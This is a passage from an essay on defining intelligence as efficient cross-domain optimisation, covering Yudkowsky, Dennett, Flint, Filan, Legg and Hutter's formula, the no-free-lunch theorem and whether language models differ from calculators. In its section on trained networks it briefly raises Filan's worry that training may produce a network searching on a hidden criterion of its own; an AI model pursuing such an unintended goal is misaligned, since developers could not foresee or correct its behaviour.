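Yudkowsky's *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) accepts all this and relies on the word "efficient" to separate evolution from intelligence. Natural selection has to test its variations on real organisms, millions of times over. Yudkowsky cites the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, who said that a graduate student can do things in an hour that evolution couldn't do in a billion years. The student notices what many options have in common and deals with them all at once, rather than imagining quadrillions of experiments. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky predicts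 that human engineers given evolution's 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would make products far superior to biology's.

Deep Blue played chess better than its programmers could, so a process can produce something better at a task than itself. Evolution therefore needn't be intelligent to have produced intelligent beings. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave a better argument for calling evolution intelligent: it has improved its own methods of search. Sexual reproduction recombines genes, for example, and some organisms mutate faster under stress. The reader called this a very alien form of intelligence. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky treats such improvements as rare and fairly simple, the sort of ideas a good programmer would have in the first ten minutes.

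He also describes evolution as design with "intelligence equal to zero", which goes further than his definition allows. The zero point of his scale is a random choice, and natural selection does much better than that because it keeps what works and builds on it. By his definition, evolution should therefore count as slightly intelligent across a great many domains. This is much less absurd than ranking evolution above the engineers, though some people will still find it absurd.

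### Water running downhill

Water reliably ends up in low places, so if we rank lower places higher, it seems to be good at reaching the top-ranked outcomes. To avoid inventing goals, Yudkowsky proposed attributing a goal only where this improves predictions. *Measuring Optimization Power* adds that there must be no better description without goals. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. The same is true of water, because gravity already explains where it ends up.

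The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this idea. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. With the *physical stance*, we work from its material and the laws of physics. With the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed, as we do when we trust an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. With the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do what serves those wants. Dennett thinks that anything whose behaviour this last strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs.

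The problem is that the strategy works widely. Dennett applies it to chess computers, clams and thermostats, and recalls an electrician who told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second best. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, the "unity condition", under which talk of goals must group cases that no single mechanism covers. A hungry animal may dig, climb, chase or wait. No chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and no others, but the animal does them all to get food. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch. That one mechanism covers every case in which the thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, so mentioning a goal adds nothing.

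Even the stricter rule seems to depend on how much the observer knows. In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, a commenter mentioned a program that plays perfect draughts. If a mechanical description is enough to rule out optimisation, then playing perfect draughts involves no more optimisation than water flowing downhill. Yudkowsky accepts that his rule concerns what the observer knows, and that a powerful enough mind could predict human brains as mere machinery. But the rule then seems to imply that people become less intelligent whenever neuroscience improves, which would be strange.

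Dennett considers Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. He argues that they would still miss patterns in human behaviour that are "perfectly objective" but show up only from the intentional stance. When someone gets out of a car to buy a bottle, an Earthling can predict that the person will get back in. A Martian would have to trace many physical paths to reach the same conclusion, and would find the Earthling's success baffling. Dennett adds that such patterns absorb physical disturbances. If the shop is shut, the person will probably try another one. This suggests that we can test a system by disturbing it and seeing whether it still gets to the same place, and the result wouldn't depend on the observer's knowledge.

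### Recovery from disturbance

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, uses this test to define an *optimising system*. Such a system tends to move from any of a large set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by making (x² − 2)² as small as possible. It starts from a guess, calculates the slope of this expression, which is 4x(x² − 2), and moves the guess a small step downhill. With a step size of 0.001, a guess of 1 has a slope of −4, so the next guess is 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84 and the next guess is 2.916, which moves back towards the root. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. But if someone overwrites the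 guess with −1, this program will settle on the negative root.

Flint applies the same test to physical systems:

| System | Disturbance | Result | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Move it up the slope | It rolls back down | Yes, weakly |
| The same ball, with a robot programmed to get it to the bottom | Put a barrier in the way | The robot lifts it over | Yes, more strongly |
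| Growing tree | Cut off a branch | The tree keeps growing to full size | Yes |
| Moving billiard balls | Move one of them | They stop in different places | No |
| Satellite in orbit | Change its speed | It stays in the new orbit | No |
| Capped bottle of water | Put a water molecule outside | It doesn't go back in | No |

The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), which criticises the idea that a system optimises for something if there would be much less of it without the system. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, so the cap would count as optimising for water in the bottle. Yudkowsky could answer that "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap. Filan is uneasy with this, because some systems are complicated and easy to predict from their code, but still seem to be optimisers. Flint has a better answer,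 which is that the cap merely keeps the water in the states where it started and can't bring any of it back.

Filan's other example is his liver. Without it he would earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine it doing anything else that would earn him much more. It is also too complex for a short mechanical description, yet it seems wrong to say that it is optimising his bank balance. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that there is generally no answer to which part does the optimising, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This reply works well for the liver, but it is less satisfying when somebody wants to know whether a component would pursue a goal if moved to another system. Filan wanted a definition that would let people check a program for optimisation before running it, and in a later review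 he wrote that he knew of none.

Flint's test excludes the bottle cap but includes the ball and water running into a valley. *Defining optimization* accepts this result and focuses mostly on agents. That seems right, as long as we don't treat "optimising" and "intelligent" as synonyms. The range of disturbances a system can overcome is a better guide to its intelligence. Yudkowsky compares an asteroid with a tiger. The asteroid won't return to its path if people push it off, whereas the tiger will follow someone who runs and wait below someone who climbs a tree. But poisoned meat will defeat the tiger, because nothing has prepared it for poison.

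A reader asked whether opaque mortgage-backed securities were the human equivalent of poisoned meat. Yudkowsky thought they were more like trying to outrun the tiger, because people can understand what is being done to them and fight back, if they think of it.

However, optimisation does not require recovery. A program could use algebra to find the same minimum in one step, faster than the program that takes small steps, but it would not correct the error if someone then overwrote its answer.

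### Thermostats, and whether optimising requires search

A thermostat passes Flint's test because, if someone opens a window and the room cools, the heating comes on and the temperature recovers. One might say that it isn't intelligent because it never considers alternatives. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, makes a related distinction between two kinds of optimisation. A *selection* process tries many options, evaluates them and keeps a good one. A *control* process, such as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile, has only one attempt, and each action affects what it can do next.

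Selection and control are often combined. A chess program is a controller during a game, because it can't take moves back, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones. Natural selection is mainly a selection process, although it fits awkwardly because each generation has to start from the previous one.

The distinction exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's measure. We can compare the result of a selection process to a random pick from the options, but for a controller we have to decide what else it could have done, and there may be several reasonable ways to do so.

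Searching through options is also a poor sign of intelligence. Natural selection searches on an enormous scale. A guided missile probably doesn't search at all, but it can track its target and calculate a course. If the water in a hot tub is too cold, turning on the heater is the right thing to do, and comparing a thousand heating schedules would waste time. The thermostat's narrowness is what counts against it. It measures one quantity, has two options, and can't deal with a room that is too hot because the building is on fire.

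### The rich person

A billionaire can hire architects, lawyers and scientists, and so achieve results that almost nobody else could. One of the first comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* was that wealth and power also allow people to achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that one can simply speak of optimisation power when raw impact matters, but that intelligence is how well someone uses resources. A better general, for example, can win with fewer troops. By this standard, one would judge the billionaire's intelligence by what they could do with an ordinary person's budget.

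It also matters where we draw the system's boundaries. Another reader described wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys an iPhone instead of designing one. The buyer and the engineers together did something difficult, but the engineers supplied most of the intelligence.

Efficiency can be given too much weight, though. One reader imagined an AI on a supercomputer that thinks at a third-grade level, and an AI on a phone that thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources. Most people would call the one on the supercomputer more intelligent. The best way to save the definition is to compare what each program could do on the same machine, but this may again leave some pairs of programs unranked.

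### Who decides what to optimise?

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is a very good optimiser by any of these tests that apply to a board game. City News Service's *Who Defines Reality* (2026) summarises an objection by Bai Tongdong, a philosopher at Fudan University, that AlphaGo mastered Go but never decided that playing Go mattered. For Bai, part of human intelligence is choosing which tasks are worth doing, so it can't consist entirely of success at objectives set by others.

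The AI researchers Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton took almost the opposite view in "Reward is Enough" (2021). They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward" (quoted in Bowling, 2022, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*). Reward here is a signal that comes from outside the agent, which learns to collect as much of it as possible. On this view, an animal that needs food develops perception, memory and planning because they help it get food, and there is no need to explain each ability separately. Sutton had earlier made a related claim, that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.

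Critics disagree about how much of this to reject. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept models based on maximising reward but think that one number can't represent several objectives at once. They would give the agent a separate score for each objective, and think that relying on a single number also makes unsafe behaviour more likely. *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues more broadly that maximising reward fails to explain what we observe of intelligence and has proved powerful only in a limited class of applications.

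Chen points out that the definition has a problem whether the reward is external or internal. If the reward is external, like money or food, the definition favours selfish and short-sighted behaviour. Defenders can reply that the reward is internal, for instance that the brain acts to minimise surprise, but nobody can measure an internal reward directly, and it can explain behaviour only after the fact.

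Even if Silver and his colleagues are right, Bai could say that their agents never choose their reward. But it isn't clear that people choose theirs either. Dennett lists the most basic human desires as survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. If someone keeps asking why a person is doing something, the final answer is usually one of these. People don't need a further reason to want comfort, and they never decided to want it.

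People do choose many goals below that level, and sometimes they choose against the process that shaped them. A monk who vows celibacy makes that decision with a brain that evolution optimised for reproduction. A Go player can decide that the game is taking up too much of their life. AlphaGo cannot make such a decision, but this is a lack of breadth, which already makes it less intelligent under the definition. Deciding whether a goal is worth pursuing, given one's other goals, is a further problem that a system can solve well or badly.

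Doing what someone else wants doesn't make a system less intelligent. One reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined a machine that spends some time with a user, works out what the user wants, and recommends a nearly perfect plan. It would be odd not to call this machine intelligent because the goals were the user's, since a good lawyer also spends most of the working day on other people's goals. Bai may have something more in mind, since he also stresses compassion and practical wisdom, which an optimisation definition leaves out. But a clever fraudster lacks them too, and we would normally call such a person unwise or cruel rather than unintelligent.

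A different objection is that some searches don't have a fixed objective at all. The AI researchers Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed *novelty search*, which looks for behaviour unlike any found before, in the hope that some of it will turn out to be a stepping stone to something useful. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, write its criterion as

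Φ(θ) = dist(b_θ, B_archive),

where θ stands for the system's current settings, b_θ for the behaviour they produce, and B_archive for all the behaviours found so far. The search maximises the distance between the new behaviour and the old ones. So there is still a criterion, although the target moves each time the archive grows. There is also a known problem with it. A system that looks only for novelty can get stuck on a television showing random static, which never repeats, and so other researchers want the system to look for things it can learn from as well. Open-ended search shows that one needn't know in advance what a good result will look like, but it still needs some way to tell which results to keep.

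### "It only predicts the next token"

An LLM involves optimisation at up to three levels. Training optimises the network's weights. The trained network may or may not search for anything itself when it runs. An agent built on the network pursues whatever goal its instructions give it. People who deny that language models are intelligent most often argue that they only predict the next token. Predicting the next token is the criterion for pre-training, which is at the first level, and we can't infer from it alone how the network meets it.

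Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, makes this argument with a comparison to evolution. Evolution optimised humans for survival and reproduction, but someone solving a maths problem is just doing maths, not thinking about sex or how the answer might lead to good grades, a job and children. It would be a mistake to conclude from the evolutionary criterion that people don't really think. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same arrangement in general terms. A slow outer process, with a criterion such as death, bankruptcy or reproductive fitness, trains a faster inner one, which may end up following a somewhat different criterion.

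Alexander admits that his comparison is slightly off, because evolution corresponds better to the companies that design the models than to next-token prediction. Next-token prediction is closer to *predictive coding*, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. If the theory is right, prediction trained us too. But the argument depends only on the distinction between the criterion used to train something and what the trained thing does.

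A team at Anthropic checked this directly in a small case by studying how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally next-token prediction. The network has to track how many characters the line already contains and compare that count with the usual length. For lines of 100 characters, a separate internal feature for each count would require 100 features, while a single feature that grew with the count would be too imprecise. According to Alexander, the network represents the count as a position along a spiral in six dimensions and makes the comparison by rotating the spiral. So it has learned a method for predicting the break and isn't just looking up which token usually follows the last one.

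Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a case history about a bat farmer with a cough. The doctor only had to record that the patient then developed a fever, but a model needs some knowledge of how the disease develops to predict the fever reliably.

The argument shows that we have to look at what the trained system does, but it doesn't prove that language models are intelligent. A network could also meet the criterion with many shallow tricks, and Alexander allows that some differences between brains and models may turn out to be important.

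### The definition applied at each level

**Training** is clearly optimisation, since further training would usually repair the damage if someone scrambled a few of the weights halfway through. It also uses more information than natural selection. Yudkowsky observed in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that natural selection would take small steps down even a smooth slope, while a person could use the slope and its curvature to leap ahead. LLM training also takes small steps, but it calculates the slope for every weight, so it doesn't have to try out random changes. It works on text, images and much else, as long as people supply the data and the criterion. By this definition, training is therefore modestly intelligent, more so than evolution and less so than an engineer. The resulting network can be much more or much less intelligent than the training process, just as Deep Blue was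 better at chess than its programmers.

**The trained network** is the hardest of the three to judge. Filan worried that developers who train a network to get high rewards might unknowingly produce one that searches for actions that score well on some criterion of its own. That can happen, but it doesn't have to. Flint says that a network that identifies faces in a single pass through its layers is not an optimising system, and an LLM also makes a single pass to produce one token. But when the software feeds the tokens back in, the model can carry out a selection process in writing, as the reasoning model did with the coffee bean riddle.

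Whether the network searches doesn't matter for Yudkowsky's definition, though, because the definition concerns results and the resources used to get them. A network that gives nearly optimal plans for the block puzzles gets the same credit whether it compared many plans or went straight to a good one. Whether it searches matters more to Filan's question of what the network might do in a situation its developers didn't foresee.

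An agent built on an LLM is the clearest case. Suppose someone tells it to fix a bug in a program. If a file is missing, it may look for another copy, and if its first repair fails a test, it may try a second. These actions have little in common except that they help to fix the bug, so the goal unites them in a way it couldn't for the thermostat. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is already the best way to make sense of LLMs in conversation, whereas we learn nothing new about a hammer by treating it as if it had beliefs. An agent's goal is also easy to change. Flint notes that altering a few memory cells could send his robot's ball to a different place, and one new sentence in the instructions can change an LLM agent's goal.

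An agent may use a great deal of computing power, so the comparison with the billionaire applies to it too, and a fair test would give its rivals the same amount. But if it reaches many kinds of goal with reasonable resources and finds ways around obstacles, it is intelligent under this definition, even though somebody else chose the goals.

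## What separates a language model from a calculator?

By the optimisation definition, an LLM agent that can fix bugs, plan routes and write speeches is intelligent. Many people who resist this conclusion compare language models to pocket calculators. A calculator turns inputs into correct outputs by mechanical steps, and hardly anyone thinks it is intelligent. A language model also works by mechanical steps, mostly multiplications and additions, so these critics argue that it isn't intelligent either.

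An undated blog post, *Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart*, compares LLMs to calculators. A computer algebra system can do calculus faster than a mathematician, but it only carries out predetermined operations and has no grasp of mathematical proof. According to the post, LLMs are skilled with words in the same way and understand just as little.

Following mechanical steps doesn't by itself show that a language model isn't intelligent. Neurons also seem to follow physical laws, so the same reasoning would show that people aren't intelligent. A critic has to find something that people have and calculators lack, and then show that language models lack it too. The blog post proposes comprehension and an internal model of the world. Defenders of language models usually reply that these models differ from calculators in breadth, the range of kinds of problem a system can solve.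 A calculator does arithmetic, while a language model can also translate a letter, debug a program and explain a joke. This seems right, but breadth is hard to define exactly.

### Why skill at arithmetic doesn't settle it

The product of two ten-digit numbers has at most twenty digits. That leaves 10²⁰ candidates, only one of which is right, so a correct answer scores log₂ 10²⁰, or about 66 bits of optimisation power. Most people are far from able to do this multiplication unaided, while a calculator with a long enough display does it instantly. If skill in a single domain were enough for intelligence, the calculator would be more intelligent than almost everyone.

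People once treated this kind of skill as a mark of intelligence. Legg and Hutter note that some intelligence tests include arithmetic and memory tasks, which are now trivial for a machine and seem to reveal nothing about its intelligence. One could object that people change the criteria for intelligence whenever a machine meets them. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote a remark attributed to John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

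In people, different abilities tend to go together, as Boring observed of test scores, so a child who is quick at sums is probably quick at other things. A calculator can't do anything else, so its speed at sums is evidence of much less than a child's, even if the skill is the same.

Breadth can't be the number of questions a system can answer, either, because a calculator that accepts eight-digit numbers can answer about 10¹⁶ different multiplication questions. These all seem to be one kind of problem, but there is no obvious way to count kinds. Addition and multiplication might be one kind or two, and so might translating from French and translating from German.

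### A formula for breadth

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, comes with a formula that says how much each environment counts:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. An environment μ is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, as long as a computer could in principle simulate it. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself.

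Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In an intelligence test, the right continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter chose weights under which agents that prefer the simpler rule do better on average.

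Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits and weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256. The table compares a generalist that does fairly well in all three with two specialists that each score perfectly in one and zero in the others.

| System | Reward at K = 3 | Reward at K = 5 | Reward at K = 8 | Legg–Hutter score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.096 | 0.60 |
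| Specialist in the K = 5 environment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.33 |
| Specialist in the K = 3 environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.33 |

The generalist beats one specialist and loses to the other, although each specialist can do only one thing. To tie with the winner, the generalist would need a reward of about 0.78 in every environment. A plain average puts the generalist first, but that depends on how we count environments. If we split the simplest one into five slightly different versions and count each separately, its specialist averages 5/7, or 0.71, and wins again. So to judge a system's breadth from a list of the things it can do, we also have to decide which of them are different and how much each one matters.

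Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low, because it does well only at chess, and the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe. They think even a crude learner would score higher. Their example is a program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, picks the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

A calculator is a harder case for the formula than Deep Blue. Arithmetic is easier to describe than chess, so an environment that sets sums and rewards correct answers should have a relatively high weight. An environment that rewards good wedding speeches would need a much longer program, since it would have to include a judge of speeches. If the program were a million bits long, the environment's weight would be 2^(−1,000,000), and writing good speeches would make no noticeable difference to the score. *Intelligence via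 ultrafilters* (2019) makes the more general point that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones.

Much of what makes language models seem broad therefore adds very little to their score under the formula. A language model might still score well, but only because it can spot simple patterns in what earns a reward. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well people would do, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information.

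*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by the quality of decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight. The objection seems fair, because even if simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, it doesn't follow that success in simple environments is worth more.

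### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure complexity relative to a *reference machine*, a computer that can run any program and has its own programming language. Switching to another machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This hardly matters for something that takes a million bits to describe, but it matters a lot in the toy case, where the first environment might take 5 bits on another machine and the second 3. The two specialists would then swap scores, even though no complexity had changed by more than two bits.

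*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly the choice of reference machine can distort the score. Suppose an environment behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else. A reference machine can be designed to give this environment a very short description, and therefore most of the weight, so that doing nothing earns almost the highest possible score. The same construction works for any other behaviour a computer could follow.

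The choice of reference machine can also lower an agent's score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, gets the top score by definition, but it can score close to the bottom with an unsuitable reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", although Hutter helped invent it.

Nobody has found a principled way to exclude such contrived machines. We could require that short programs translate between the chosen machine and an ordinary one, but then we would have to choose the ordinary one. The problem may be less serious in practice. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness turned the formula into a test by drawing random environments from a simple reference machine. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the machine made no qualitative difference.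 But they had tried only one basic design, and they still called dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

If every possible problem had equal weight, no system would be better than any other, according to the no-free-lunch theorem. Equal weighting therefore cannot replace these choices.

Suppose a rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each of three objects. A learner sees the answers for the first two, both "yes", and has to guess the third. Two of the eight possible rules fit those answers, and one gives "yes" for the third object while the other gives "no". If all the rules are equally likely, any guess has a 50% chance of being right, whatever method the learner uses.

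Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove the general version. If all rules are equally likely, the answers a learner has seen give it no information about the ones it hasn't. Even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to argue that truly general intelligence is impossible. They add that a general system with finite energy would have to spread it over infinitely many tasks, leaving almost nothing for each. They don't think people are general either, because evolution specialised us for survival in the physical world, and they say we fail to notice our blind spots. They consider Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time,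 good at chess only by human standards, because writing a program that plays much better is no longer difficult.

The no free lunch theorem rules out breadth over all possible problems, but almost all of those are noise that nobody needs to solve. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, using the same notion of complexity as Legg and Hutter. The chance that a random string has a description at least k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k), or about one in 500,000 for a saving of 20 bits. But real data usually compress very well, which means that they contain patterns.

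Goldblum and colleagues also found that learners made for one domain can exploit patterns in others. They arranged tables of data about subjects such as airline delays as if the numbers were pixels, and gave them to networks designed for images. The networks still generalised well, although the tables had no spatial structure. In another experiment, GPT-3 assigned much higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and the difference was greater in its larger versions. Untrained language models with random weights showed a similar tendency. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to settle on when several fit the data, and a bias towards simple patterns is useful in many domains.

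This also weakens the argument from finite energy, which assumes that every task needs its own share of energy. Someone who learns English grammar can use it in letters, contracts and jokes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes our world as "massively structured" and says it is absurd to apply the theorem's assumption to real situations.

A regular world doesn't guarantee success. Lattimore and Hutter prove that favouring simple rules gives some advantage over guessing, but they call this result extremely weak. A learner also needs suitable examples. In one of their illustrations, the correct answer for each four-digit binary number is its first digit. If the learner sees only the eight numbers that start with 0, it will probably choose the simplest rule, "always 0", and get the other eight wrong.

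Goldfeder and colleagues are still right that specialists often beat generalists within their speciality. A calculator multiplies more reliably than a language model and with less computation, and this would probably remain true however good language models became. That is a reason to give the model a calculator as a tool, but it doesn't cast doubt on the model's greater breadth.

### A computer can run any program

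In December 2025 Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that he was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that human brains and AI foundation models, which include LLMs, are approximately *Turing machines*. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. Hassabis thinks such a system could in theory learn anything computable.

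Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Another difficulty is that many ordinary devices are approximately Turing machines, including laptops and programmable calculators with enough memory added. If breadth meant the range of programs a machine can run, such a calculator would be about as broad as anything could be.

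In Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?*, Carson Johnston considers the idea that intelligence is the capacity to execute functions "flexibly and adaptively" by interacting with an environment. On this view, a system is more intelligent the more functions it can perform, so the ability to compute anything computable could be the maximum. Johnston presents the idea as unfinished and admits that it may be too deflationary. The definition needs the words "flexibly and adaptively", because without them a laptop with no software installed would count as highly intelligent.

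A language model differs from a calculator in that it can work out which calculations a problem needs. Suppose someone wants to know how much paint to buy for a room that is 5 metres long and 4 metres wide, with walls 2.5 metres high. The walls have an area of 2 × (5 + 4) × 2.5 = 45 square metres. Subtracting 3 for the door and window leaves 42, and two coats make 84. If a litre covers 10 square metres, the job needs 8.4 litres. A calculator can do each of these sums, but only after the person has worked out which ones to do, whereas a language model can start from the question in ordinary words.

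Finding the right program is often harder than running it. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, and very few of them will do any particular job. The programmer, not the computer, deserves the credit for picking one that does, as with Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had done a lot of work on it. Hassabis made a similar point when he told LeCun that the amazing thing about people and chess is that they invented it.

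Hassabis's argument is therefore better than it first appears, because he was talking about what a system can *learn*, and a laptop learns nothing unless someone gives it a learning program. But what a network could learn with unlimited time, memory and data differs from what a trained model can do when someone asks it a question. Training finds much of a language model's program in advance, and the model puts together the rest when it answers.

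### Measuring generality and dropping "intelligence"

If breadth is so important, perhaps we should measure it directly instead of asking about intelligence, as *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes for language models. The paper argues that scores on tests of supposed intelligence don't predict what users care about. Models that did better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, did not reliably do better on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. People may prefer an answer for its tone, which weakens this evidence, but the result does show that one test can't stand in for the other.

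Dhar and colleagues distinguish three assumptions behind intelligence testing: that a system should do well on a broad range of tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent its ability, and that a real inner property called intelligence explains its success. They keep only the first, and define a model's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from some distribution Q, which describes how often each task comes up.

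They support this with a story about three engineers who design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One aims for good average performance across all three and succeeds. Another prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. But that incompatibility is an assumption of the story. Whether real tasks conflict is an empirical question, and Goldblum's results suggest that many have a lot in common.

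Their definition also has nearly the same form as Legg and Hutter's, with Q in place of the weights 2^(−K). If all three environments in the toy case are equally common, the generalist wins. If 80% of tasks come from the K = 5 environment, its specialist scores 0.8 and beats the generalist's 0.6. The weights still have to be chosen, but the choice is easier to defend because a company can set Q to match what its customers ask for, without claiming that these are the right weights for intelligence as such.

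Dhar and colleagues recognise that two models can have the same average even if one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at trivial ones. They therefore also look at how success changes with difficulty, and call a model more general if its successes are less spread out along the difficulty scale. Used alone, this measure can favour weak systems. By their formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond scores about 3.5 for generality, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 scores about 0.11. The measure should therefore be used with a separate measure of how much the system can do.

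Generality is probably the more useful concept for choosing a product. It doesn't completely replace intelligence, because average performance on familiar tasks doesn't explain why a model succeeds or how it will cope with a task outside Q. People who ask whether a model is intelligent often want to know both.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel keep the word "intelligence" but deny that it names a single scale running from narrow AI through people to superintelligence. They define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Goals and environments are so varied that there is no neutral way to list and weight them. A system that scores 3.56 on one model of general intelligence will score very differently on another that is about as plausible. They also see no sharp break between narrow and general systems, since every system is narrow in some ways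 and general to some degree.

They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI's uneven mix of abilities and weaknesses is unlike ours. They cite the philosopher Susan Schneider, who says that chatbots have moved beyond the "calculator-like kind of intelligence" of chess and Go programs. Even so, chatbots can struggle with basic tasks such as counting.

Strange mistakes don't prove that a system lacks intelligence. Small changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image-recognition program badly misclassify it. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that these programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't detect, though critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs have no real understanding of what they show. People also make ridiculous mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes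 that they lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue persuasively that there is no single scale of intelligence, but we don't always need one to compare two systems. If one system does at least as well as another at everything, and better at some things, it ranks higher whichever of those things we give weight to. This is very nearly true of a language model that can use a calculator, compared with the calculator alone. Even without a calculator, the model ranks lower only if we give arithmetic almost all the weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. The choice of weights matters much more when we compare a language model with a person, because each can do things that the other can't.

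Breadth is a matter of degree. A basic calculator can do four arithmetic operations, and there are many systems between it and a language model, including spreadsheets, computer algebra systems and programs that play several games. Adding one more kind of problem never turns an unintelligent system into an intelligent one. The ability to find a method for a new problem also comes in degrees. It looks more like a difference of kind because a basic calculator has none of it, but a computer algebra system that chooses between several ways to solve an equation has a little.

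The calculator argument still fails. A puddle and an ocean differ only in how much water they contain, but the fact that a ship can't float in a puddle doesn't show that it can't float on an ocean. Someone can consistently hold that a calculator has too little intelligence to be worth calling intelligent and that a language model has a good deal.

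## Do the achievements of frontier models show intelligence or stored skill?

A student can pass an exam by working out the answers or by having seen the questions before, and we can't tell which from the mark alone. A language model can do far more kinds of things than a calculator, but its developers trained it on a large share of everything people have written, so it may be like the student who had seen the questions. Its breadth would then come from an enormous stock of skills, each learned from many examples, and it would struggle with any really new problem. To find out, we need new questions, and it is hard to be sure that a question is new to a model trained on so much text.

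### The case that general intelligence is already here

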